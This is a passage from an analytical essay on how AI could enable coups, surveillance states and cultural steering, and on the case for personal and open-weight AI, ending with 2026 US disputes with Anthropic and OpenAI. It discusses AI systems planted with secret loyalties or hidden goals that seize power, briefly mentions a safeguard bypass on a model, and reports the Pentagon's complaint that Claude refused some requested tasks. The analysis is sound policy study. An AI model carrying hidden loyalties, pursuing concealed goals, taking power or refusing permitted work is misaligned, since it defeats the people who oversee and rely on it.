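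On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superhuman AI, that their chief executives will face few constraints, and that those executives will want more power. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that it would work. Giving two such steps a 40% chance each yields 16%. He also wondered whether his figure should be higher, since either a company or the government could stage a coup. The estimate shows that someone who has studied the question closely takes it seriously, but little more. He considers the risk greater in countries that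 are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders already hold much of the power.

### When states no longer need their people

A society could also lose its hold on its rulers without any plot. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse institutions. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need of healthy, educated, productive citizens, so it has less reason to invest in them or to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in that position, and so could every company. Drago and Laine expect powerful actors to stop investing in people they no longer need. (Their remedy relies on technologies that keep people economically useful.)

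Drago and Laine support this with older examples of technology shifting the balance of power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and economic inequality fell. These examples are suggestive, but the resource curse is only a tendency. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. Drago and Laine would probably reply that votes count only while somebody with power has a reason to respect the result.

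*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a broader process in which people, even powerful ones, might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought, without any sudden seizure of power. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the systems' dependence on human participation matters more. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and the people who carry out laws can use their discretion. If AI took over these roles, elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

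In the paper's account of culture, ideas and customs compete for human attention. Many harmful ideas have spread, but an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can also create, pass on and select ideas. Culture might then drift towards whatever AI systems transmit most easily, and faster than people can learn to resist its harmful forms. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave similarly.

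Nobody intends this drift, so it isn't cultural steering. But people might ask the state to protect them from it, and a state that decides which AI-made culture is acceptable would have the power it needs to steer culture. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about money. If the state taxed AI companies and distributed the proceeds, citizens would be better off but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

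*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while a large part of the work still required people, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

### AI surveillance in use

Of the ways AI could support tyranny, there is most evidence for surveillance. Secret police once needed large numbers of people to watch and listen. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour involved.

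The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses unrest comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of local unrest with records of what police agencies bought. After an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing later unrest in places with and without it would mislead. The economists instead used weather conditions that bring more people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in areas whose police had already accumulated more AI than it did elsewhere. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference.

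Police agencies that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, measured example of a state needing fewer people to keep control. The contracts also helped the suppliers, which were producing about 49% more software products two years later. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese practice in more detail. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police tracked down and visited people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the time. A town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered a camera system that would detect gathering crowds and raise an alarm. Shanghai prosecutors use a model that recommends whether to prosecute, and a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and send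 an approval form to a superior. A human still does the job, but being lenient takes more work than being severe. In Xinjiang, where the state has subjected Uyghurs to mass surveillance, police had orders to follow a computer system's warnings without question, although early versions misclassified people.

Ryan and colleagues also note that online censorship still relies on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement, that generative AI in city surveillance is at an early stage, and that some of the capabilities officials and vendors describe may be little more than marketing. Claims that software can predict dissent deserve the same caution. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes documents showing that the Chinese company Geedge Networks is developing software to estimate a citizen's "political risk" before the person has done anything in public. Such software could frighten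 people even if its estimates were wildly inaccurate.

Surveillance technology is spreading. Hong Kong's police turned on facial recognition across their camera network on 16 November 2026. AFP's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that the network has roughly 5,000 cameras, with plans for 60,000 by 2028. The police credit the cameras with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases, and their commissioner promised that the new system "won't be abused". Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that a Russian court restricted a pensioner's freedom for three years after surveillance footage identified him as the person who had written "No to War" on buildings.

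Democracies use similar tools. British police scanned faces at a Premier League match in October 2026, and Indian police reportedly used facial recognition to arrest people on their way to protests, according to press reports collected in *The global net* (Anna, 2026). In 2024 the European Union banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Courts, journalists and elections can restrain such systems in a democracy, but a government that got rid of those restraints would still have the cameras.

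### Why such a regime might last

Surveillance, censorship and steering each make the others more effective. Censorship stops people from learning how many others share their complaints, surveillance makes it dangerous to find out, and steering reduces the number who have complaints. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) points out that cameras deter people from going to protests. The lack of protest then looks like consent. The same uncertainty that lets a tenth of an army carry out a coup can keep an unpopular government in office, because each opponent thinks the others support it.

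AI assistants could connect all three. A government with access to the conversations a host stores could use them to find critics and write better propaganda. Competition can also help repression. Ryan and colleagues found that China's censorship laws have created a market in which big technology companies sell censorship tools to smaller ones, which makes obeying the rules cheaper.

Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers changed sides, workers went on strike, the economy failed or the ruler's allies fell out. AI could weaken each of these threats. In Forethought's account, a coup leader could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems and instruct those systems to preserve the regime's goals far into the future. Davidson suggests on AXRP that a dictator might also keep the efficiency of free markets by leaving most decisions to them and placing loyal AI only at the important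 points. He says he has not thought this through.

Such a regime would also have weaknesses. If many of its weapons and offices ran on closely related software, one flaw could expose them all to an enemy. Its AI might also have goals that the ruler didn't know about. Forethought says AI systems like these could help a coup succeed and later take power themselves. The dictator would then lose power, but the population would probably still not be free.

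### Would rulers still need people?

A ruler with a loyal AI workforce wouldn't have to replace everyone. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and a loyal minority of machines might be enough if the remaining forces stayed passive. Critics can object that the ruler would still depend on people who make chips, run power stations and repair robots. In China, officers still knock on doors and reviewers still check posts, which supports this objection so far. The people still needed would each have more leverage, but there would be fewer of them, and a small group is easier to pay or threaten than a whole population.

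Institutions may also adapt. Legislatures can restrict surveillance, armies can refuse to put too many weapons under one person's command, and Forethought proposes safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions resist economic incentives, but expect the incentives to prevail in the long run because states have to compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check, since all three face the same pressure to adopt AI and a failure in one can spread to the others. For instance, companies can spend the profits from replacing workers on lobbying. These are good reasons not to rely on institutions adapting by themselves, but they don't show that deliberate reform would fail. The outcome may depend mostly on whether AI changes faster than laws do.

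These scenarios are somewhat less speculative than they were in April 2025, when Forethought conceded that its own required AI far beyond what existed. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at leading AI companies, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People still direct most of this work, but an AI company that could do its research with very few employees is now much easier to imagine. Physical automation is further off. No country has a robot army that could replace its soldiers, and no economy can yet do without most of its workers. A robot coup and a full intelligence curse therefore remain speculative, but AI surveillance already exists, and AI-assisted backsliding would require fewer new developments.

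### Persuasion and other sources of power

These routes to tyranny differ in how much they depend on changing people's minds.

| Route | Main source of power | Part that persuasion plays |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistants that most people use | Persuasion | It is the whole method |
| A leader who dismantles checks from within | Persuasion, surveillance and selective use of the law | Wins elections and justifies emergency powers |
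| A coup with military AI | Force | Small; the plotters mainly have to deceive testers and officials |
| A surveillance state | Surveillance, backed by police | Useful but not essential |
| The intelligence curse | Economic independence from citizens | Small |
| Gradual disempowerment | Economic independence, together with cultural drift | Large in culture, though nobody has to direct it |

An AI assistant that people control themselves could most plausibly help against routes to tyranny that depend on persuasion. It might help its owner recognise propaganda, but it could not stop a drone or make a government depend on its owner's taxes. It would probably help more early on, because a leader who is dismantling a democracy from within at first needs voters, judges and soldiers to cooperate, but needs their cooperation less as checks on power disappear.

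## The argument for distributed personal AI, premise by premise

Advocates of personal AI rarely set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from its main versions, it has six premises:

1. AI assistants will mediate much of what people read, write and decide.
2. Whoever controls a widely used assistant can steer it, and governments can compel that party.
3. When only a few parties control the assistants, people find steering hard to notice or escape.
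4. AI that individuals control gives them a way out, rival sources, means of scrutiny and bargaining power.
5. These protections are enough to deter or undo steering and tyranny.
6. The protection is worth the risks of distributing powerful AI.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, premises 4 and 5 describe a remedy, and premise 6 describes the remedy's drawback. Someone can accept the first three premises and still doubt the remedy.

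The evidence for the danger is stronger. China's rules on generated content show that a government can compel the companies that provide assistants, and the Grok incident showed how quickly a person with access can make an assistant promote a message. In the autocomplete experiments, most people who received slanted suggestions called them balanced. Premise 1 is still partly a forecast, because reading an assistant's answer is very different from letting it decide.

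Premise 3 needs a correction, because having several assistants makes people safer only if the parties that control them don't all answer to the same authority. China has many competing AI companies, but every public chatbot there has to pass the same tests on political content, so another Chinese company would add little protection.

### Four advocates

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues mainly from premise 1. At UN Open Source Week in 2026, he predicted that people will wear smart glasses and put their questions to an assistant that is always with them (transcript in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). If a handful of American and Chinese companies owned those assistants, he said, culture and democracy would be in danger, because "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He therefore wants people to have many different assistants "for the same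 reason we need a high diversity of the press". Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, so he proposes that they train one together, through a project called Tapestry, and let anyone adapt it.

LeCun's version requires less than the others. Nobody has to intend a slant, since an unintended bias could still make a culture more uniform if everyone used the same assistant. Individuals don't have to own anything either, because a university or a charity could run the assistant for them. But a government could also adapt the shared model and make it the default for its citizens. Most people in that country would then use the same assistant, even if the world had many.

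He dismisses the risks in premise 6. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compared people who want to block open models to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting printing, in a talk at the VivaTech conference. He thinks language models spread knowledge but don't generate it. In his UN speech, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks they can invent things "a little bit". The exception for coding matters because cyberattacks depend on code.

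Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, is more worried about the government. He explained why in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* in March 2026, just after the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ball expects advanced AI to matter to both national security and free speech. The state will therefore have legitimate reasons to control it, but also bad ones, because citizens could use it to challenge those in power. He expects this conflict to last for decades, and says that "open weight is the insurance policy".

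This claim is modest, because Ball doesn't promise that open models would defeat a government that abused its power. He relies only on premise 2 and on the way out in premise 4. He also wonders who will pay for open models, because he doesn't think anyone can count on companies to keep releasing them out of generosity. He is optimistic about them in the long run but "fairly bearish" about the next five years, because he expects the leading American companies to pull further ahead as their advantages in compute, data and talent compound. He now thinks a global consortium of the kind LeCun wants is more likely, though he calls it "a socialist outcome" and probably a bad one for the world.

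Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to put the argument into practice. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he describes running one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on his laptop so that he doesn't have to entrust his whole life to AI in somebody else's data centre. The model can read his email and messages, but it needs his approval before it writes to anyone else. Buterin hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that requiring both to approve a risky step is much safer than relying on either. He would also like many groups to maintain rival scam-detecting models based on different values, so that users have a real choice. People who can't afford a powerful laptop could pool money with friends to buy one and share it.

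For now, Buterin uses local models as a hedge, alongside hosted ones. When Qwen failed at some difficult cryptographic code, he turned to Claude, and he admits that local AI is far too weak for many of the tasks he cares about most. He also warns that a maker could hide a backdoor in open weights. His case depends on premise 4, particularly the part about having a way out. His answer to premise 6 is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a proposal to speed up technologies that protect people without central control.

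Drago and Laine worry more about whether rulers will still need people than about what people read. Their plan in The Intelligence Curse has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. Avert means building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI. Diffuse means spreading AI that makes people more productive, including cheap open models, local computing power and models that people fine-tune to their own knowledge and judgement. Democratize means strengthening democratic institutions, partly with AI that uncovers corruption.

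Drago and Laine's version depends mostly on bargaining power. They argue, for example, that open models would force AI companies to lower their prices. If an AI worker cost $20,000 a year, a company could afford to replace an employee with it, but few individuals could afford one. Drago and Laine don't accept premise 5 as it stands, because they think distributed AI and good institutions need each other. They answer premise 6 by arguing that the defences should come first, since an AI catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise everything.

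The Intelligence Curse disagrees with LeCun about whether a language model can be neutral. It suggests that models could serve as trusted advisers because they have something like a "point-of-view from nowhere". If LeCun is right that every model is biased, a population that trusted one adviser for its neutrality would be especially easy to steer.

### A corruption scandal

The four protections in premise 4 work differently, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took money from a builder in return for contracts. The government secretly orders the company that runs the country's dominant assistant to play the story down. The assistant stops mentioning the story in news summaries. Anyone who asks about it gets an answer in which every statement is true, but which opens with the minister's denial, followed by a reminder that no court has convicted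 anybody.

The company's new instruction doesn't reach people who run their own assistants, so they are protected even if they never learn that the order exists. Their model's maker also finished training it before the scandal broke, and so couldn't have trained it to excuse this particular minister, though the maker may have given it a more general slant. But this also means the training data contains nothing about the scandal, so the model has to search for news. It may find very little if the government has given the main search engine a similar order. And if only 3% of the population run their own assistants, the other 97% still get the slanted answer.

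Rival assistants can also help people who don't own one. If someone whose assistant mentioned the story brings it up at work, a colleague who then asks the dominant assistant may notice how little its answer contains. This depends on the rivals having different information, because ten assistants that search the same obedient news sites will give versions of the same account. The assistants also depend on journalists. If the newspaper hadn't investigated and persuaded the builder's accountant to talk, they would have had nothing to report.

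Independent AI also lets people scrutinise both the dominant assistant and the government. Researchers could put the same questions to the dominant assistant and to several independent models, asking about this minister and about opposition politicians who face similar accusations. If the dominant assistant were much more cautious about the minister and the independent models weren't, that would be good evidence of a slant, though not proof that the government ordered it. Reporters could also look for other suspicious contracts. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, hopes that language models will let reporters and citizens search government data too large for anyone to read. A hosted model could do this too, but its host would have a record of every contract the reporter asked about, which the government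 might demand. A model on the reporter's own laptop leaves no such record with a company.

Bargaining power could stop the order before it took effect. The company might challenge it in court for fear of losing customers, or the government might never issue it because it expected to be found out. Ball describes a similar pressure on American AI companies. Foreign governments already worry that Washington could switch off the closed models they depend on, which makes them more interested in open ones. In the scandal, however, the order comes from the state and customers can put pressure only on the company, and most companies would rather lose a tenth of their users than their licence to operate.

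Using a personal AI to avoid the slant protects only its owner, but a few dozen competent researchers with their own models could expose the slant to everyone if they had somewhere to publish. A small number of independent organisations with good models of their own may therefore matter more against this kind of steering than a personal AI in every home.

### The free press

Peru's government secretly controlled the news in the 1990s. The country had elections, courts, an opposition and private media, but its secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed people in all of them to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power. He demanded receipts, and *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to compare the bribes. Most of the politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, while the owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much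 as a politician. Montesinos spent less than $300,000 a month on a majority in Congress and more than $3 million a month on television. He paid one channel $500,000 a month to let him review each day's news programmes before they aired.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most to remove it. The prices may exaggerate the difference, because it takes a larger bribe to tempt the owner of a television channel than to tempt a judge. Still, Montesinos thought that controlling television was worth most of his bribe money. He was right to fear it. In 2000, after an election that many people considered rigged, television broadcast one of his own secret recordings, in which he paid an opposition politician to change sides, and the government fell.

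The case partly supports LeCun's comparison, since a ruler was plainly afraid of independent media. But Peru had five private broadcasters, and Montesinos bought all five, so having separate owners did not keep them independent. He also bought one of the two cable news services. The other, Channel N, stayed independent, but it cost more than most Peruvians could pay and had only tens of thousands of viewers. Personal AI could end up in a similar position if it works well only on expensive laptops.

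In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, a government finds it harder to control the news when there are many independent outlets. Suppose a scandal is worth $1 million to an outlet that reports it alone. If all the outlets agree to stay silent, any one of them could earn that million by breaking the agreement, so the government has to pay each of them about $1 million. Silencing two outlets costs about $2 million, and silencing fifty costs about $50 million. Kennedy and Prat (2019) point out that concentration also does harm because an organisation with a large audience is better placed to manipulate voters.

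This reasoning only partly applies to AI. A government that can silence companies by law doesn't have to bribe each of them. News outlets also compete to break stories, whereas few people would choose an AI assistant for its coverage of one minister. The reasoning fits models that people run themselves better, because the government would have to bribe or threaten a very large number of owners. It could still pressure the few companies that make the models.

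Governments can also control the press without closing any outlets. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes how they use ownership, financial dependence and the law to influence outlets that continue to publish. A reader who sees a full newsstand may assume the newspapers are independent. An AI market could be just as misleading if dozens of assistants with different names ran on the same two or three models.

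Printing, which LeCun also offers as a precedent, had large effects, but they took a long time. Stanley notes that it helped to break the medieval Church's near-monopoly on interpreting the written word. But rulers could print too, and two centuries after Gutenberg, Louis XIV ruled France as an absolute monarch with the help of censors and licensed printers. A society can also make a centralised medium safer. Stanley thinks that broadcast television naturally suits despotic governments, but that independent control, free speech rights and competition can counteract this, none of which requires viewers to own television stations.

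### The personal computer

Drago and Laine prefer a more recent comparison, the personal computer. They think that if it had never caught on, computers would have gone on concentrating power in large companies and bureaucracies. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, recalls this history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). In the 1960s, many on the American left hated computers, which were huge machines made by companies such as IBM and tied to the military. A group of Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could liberate people, and their movement led to the Apple II.

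Barak shares their hopes but thinks AI is developing in the opposite direction. Computers became more personal as they got smaller and cheaper, while the most capable AI systems keep getting bigger and need ever larger data centres. The comparison with personal computers is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because models that fit on a laptop are also improving. Barak expects power to concentrate unless people decide otherwise. He favours checks and balances, and argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have "a monopoly on intelligence".

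Personal computers have also done less to restrain rulers than early enthusiasts hoped. They made it easier to publish and to organise protests, but China has more than a billion internet users and is still a one-party state. In January 2011 the Egyptian government shut down most of the country's internet access during mass protests. President Hosni Mubarak fell the following month anyway, and within three years the army was back in power. Owning a computer didn't stop people from becoming dependent on large companies either. They now use their computers mainly to connect to computers that others own, including the servers that run hosted chatbots.

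### The right to bear arms

George Orwell thought that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks favour despotism, while rifles and muskets are "inherently democratic". Stanley applies this to language models. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies could build such a model. By 2025 he had some hope that language models would be more like muskets, since more organisations could build them and some useful ones ran on ordinary computers.

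The comparison with privately owned guns has only mixed historical support. American colonists fought the British army partly with their own muskets, but they needed French help to win. Yemen has long had one of the most heavily armed populations in the world, yet Ali Abdullah Saleh ruled there for more than thirty years. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white supremacists overthrew an elected local government. In these cases, widespread gun ownership helped whichever group was best organised, which wasn't always the public.

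Buterin's own example suggests that it matters whether a technology favours attack or defence. According to Unchained, he credits Switzerland's mountains with helping to keep political power local, because they made it hard for communities to attack one another. Rifles can be used for both attack and defence. An assistant that recognises propaganda is more like the mountains, since it protects its owner without threatening others. But the same model might also help somebody write malware, and people can support private ownership of rifles without supporting it for missiles.

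Governments can also change how a technology affects the balance of power. Soviet dissidents used copying machines to spread forbidden texts, but Stanley points out that manufacturers can build in marks that link each page to the machine that printed it. China's requirement that AI services on people's own devices keep logs and fetch new keyword lists is a similar measure. Alex Chalmers, whose essay is the subject of Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs*, argues that decentralisation works only within a framework that coordinates local actors, sets boundaries and intervenes when something goes wrong. The history of all these technologies supports his view, because spreading them helped most where laws and organisations protected their users.

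### What an adviser cannot do

Premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument. An independent assistant can answer propaganda, but information restrains a ruler only if people act on it and the ruler needs something from them. Montesinos's recording was dangerous because Fujimori depended on politicians, voters and soldiers who could abandon him. A ruler with an automated army and a loyal AI workforce could stay in power even if everyone watched such a recording.

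The same problem arises with economic power. A laptop that helps its owner work faster doesn't oblige anyone to employ the owner. Raffel, who favours local models, admits that a company would have no obvious reason to keep a worker with a local model if an AI worker could do the job cheaply. He suggests creating a "Colin model" that reproduces his own voice, tastes and preferences, so that anyone who wanted the model would have to work with him. This plan would require a way to prevent the theft of such models, and it would help only those whose style or knowledge somebody wanted to pay for.

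*The Intelligence Curse* has a similar long-term proposal. Each person would have AI agents that depend on that person's judgement and earn income for them, and the state would tax the person's income instead of the agents' activities. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, defend the idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and no central planner can collect it. For instance, a corporation might never notice that everyone on a certain street wants a coffee shop. To gather all such knowledge, they write, a central AI would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person.

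People already give AI hosts some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could collect, as when a shopkeeper discusses customers, suppliers and plans with a hosted assistant. This supports Drago and Laine's advice to keep AI personal, but weakens their hope if most people use hosted assistants. Drago and Laine also acknowledge that a government can rule a territory while managing it badly. Hayek's argument suggests that a central AI planner would make a country poorer than it could be, and many rulers have accepted a poorer country in return for power.

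Supporters can fairly reply that personal AI doesn't need to defeat an automated army if it can help prevent one person from controlling it. A free press can't stop tanks either, but it makes a coup harder to prepare in secret. As long as rulers still need voters, officials and soldiers, independent AI advisers can help those people recognise an abuse of power and learn that others object to it too. Widely available models could also reduce the advantage of exclusive access to AI, which is a risk factor for a coup. They might help outsiders test AI systems for secret loyalties, but only if they were good enough to find what a more advanced system had hidden.

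In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine object to considering only permanent solutions. They don't claim that making people more productive with AI will protect them forever, but they argue that each year that people remain economically useful gives them another year to pass laws and acquire a stake in the economy. A society that is still democratic and prosperous when that period ends will be better placed to decide what to do next.

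This reply is convincing, but it doesn't always support AI that individuals own. Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on coups, discussed remedies for extreme concentration of power in an interview with Qureshi. She was excited about AI tools that help people make sense of the world, which a personal assistant could provide. But she also wanted several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. A court or legislature with a frontier model could, for example, examine the software that a president wanted to install in the army, which a million laptop owners could not do.

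The reply also replaces premise 5 with a weaker claim, that personal AI makes steering and tyranny less likely. That is easier to believe, but it makes premise 6 harder to defend, because supporters then need stronger evidence that open models are safe. Davidson's admittedly made-up figure for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is 10%. If distributing AI would prevent the coup entirely, it might be worth a good deal of risk. If it would only reduce the chance to 9%, it would do more harm than good by adding more than one percentage point to the chance of an equally terrible disaster.

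## Who can switch an AI off: government power over access

Someone else can take a closed model away from its users or change it without their agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. Companies revoke access for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it retired two Claude models in mid-2026. The US government also restricted access to leading closed models three times between February and June of that year.

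Cultural steering depends on changing what AI models say, and a government that takes a model offline doesn't necessarily do that. People notice at once when an assistant stops working, and they can look for another. If a government quietly gets a company to change its assistant's answers, most users will go on trusting the assistant. The power to withdraw a model can still help a government steer culture, because a company that fears losing its product has a reason to accept other demands.

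### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

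This did not satisfy the department. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

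The department reasonably worried that a tool it planned operations around might not work when needed. Claude had reportedly refused some tasks the government requested, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The company had trained its restrictions into the model and could in theory add more in an update. "All lawful use" would also have left Congress and the courts, rather than a supplier, to decide what soldiers may do. When an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

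Anthropic's defenders answer that it was open about its restrictions and sabotaged nothing. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August a district judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under the law that requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "honest and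 upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department.

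The designation did not take Claude away from the public. In this dispute, the department was the user whose access could be revoked. It complained that a maker can shape a tool its user relies on, and advocates of personal AI make a similar complaint about chatbots.

### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

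The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on the export regulations, which let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. They fit the transfer of a model's weights better than access to a hosted model, because a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

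David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. If that is accurate, each extra day the model stayed online might have helped attackers.

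Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow flaw exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In a letter covered by Gizmodo, opponents of the order pointed out that it also took the models away from American security professionals who could use them for defence. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. Both points make it harder to believe that security was the only motive, though they don't show that the flaw was minor.

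Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The two sides may be closer on principle than the episode suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. But he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which an unexplained letter doesn't provide.

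### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the launch to around 20 government-approved organisations, which it did not name. According to Fortune (2026), the hacking abilities of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models had alarmed officials, who wanted to keep such abilities from criminals and hostile states. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. If officials suspect that a model is dangerous, delaying it by about two weeks for testing is a modest burden.

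OpenAI was responding to a request, and AlgeriaTech describes the review as part of a voluntary scheme that the administration set up on 2 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that the company received government approval, but a White House official disputed this, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies don't need permission. The difference between a voluntary review and a required one may have mattered little to OpenAI, which had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline. Still, a source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that limited access was "not our preferred long term model".

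### From access to answers

Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Of the three cases, this comes closest to showing that control over access can become control over a model's behaviour. But the changes may have been to the model's safeguards against hacking, which would be content moderation, or even to the release plan. The reasons officials gave in these cases concerned weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, not what the models told people about politics or history.

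Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the limits of such pressure. The Pentagon wanted Claude to do more and punished Anthropic severely, but the company kept its two restrictions. Anthropic could survive without the contract, whereas a Chinese company that refuses to meet the content rules can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. Those rules are much better evidence that a government can dictate an assistant's answers than anything the US government did in 2026.

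The appeals court's ruling could matter more in future because every AI company shapes its model's behaviour in post-training. If that counts as manipulation, the department could probably exclude almost any supplier whose training it disliked. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition. A company that wanted federal contracts would then have a reason to ask officials what they want before training its next model.

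### Restricting Chinese open models

Competitors saw the June order as an opportunity. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare reports that both were responding to the American action. A government can't disable copies of a model that people have already downloaded by sending a letter to the company that made it. To restrict open models, it has to stop their release or put pressure on the people who host and use them.

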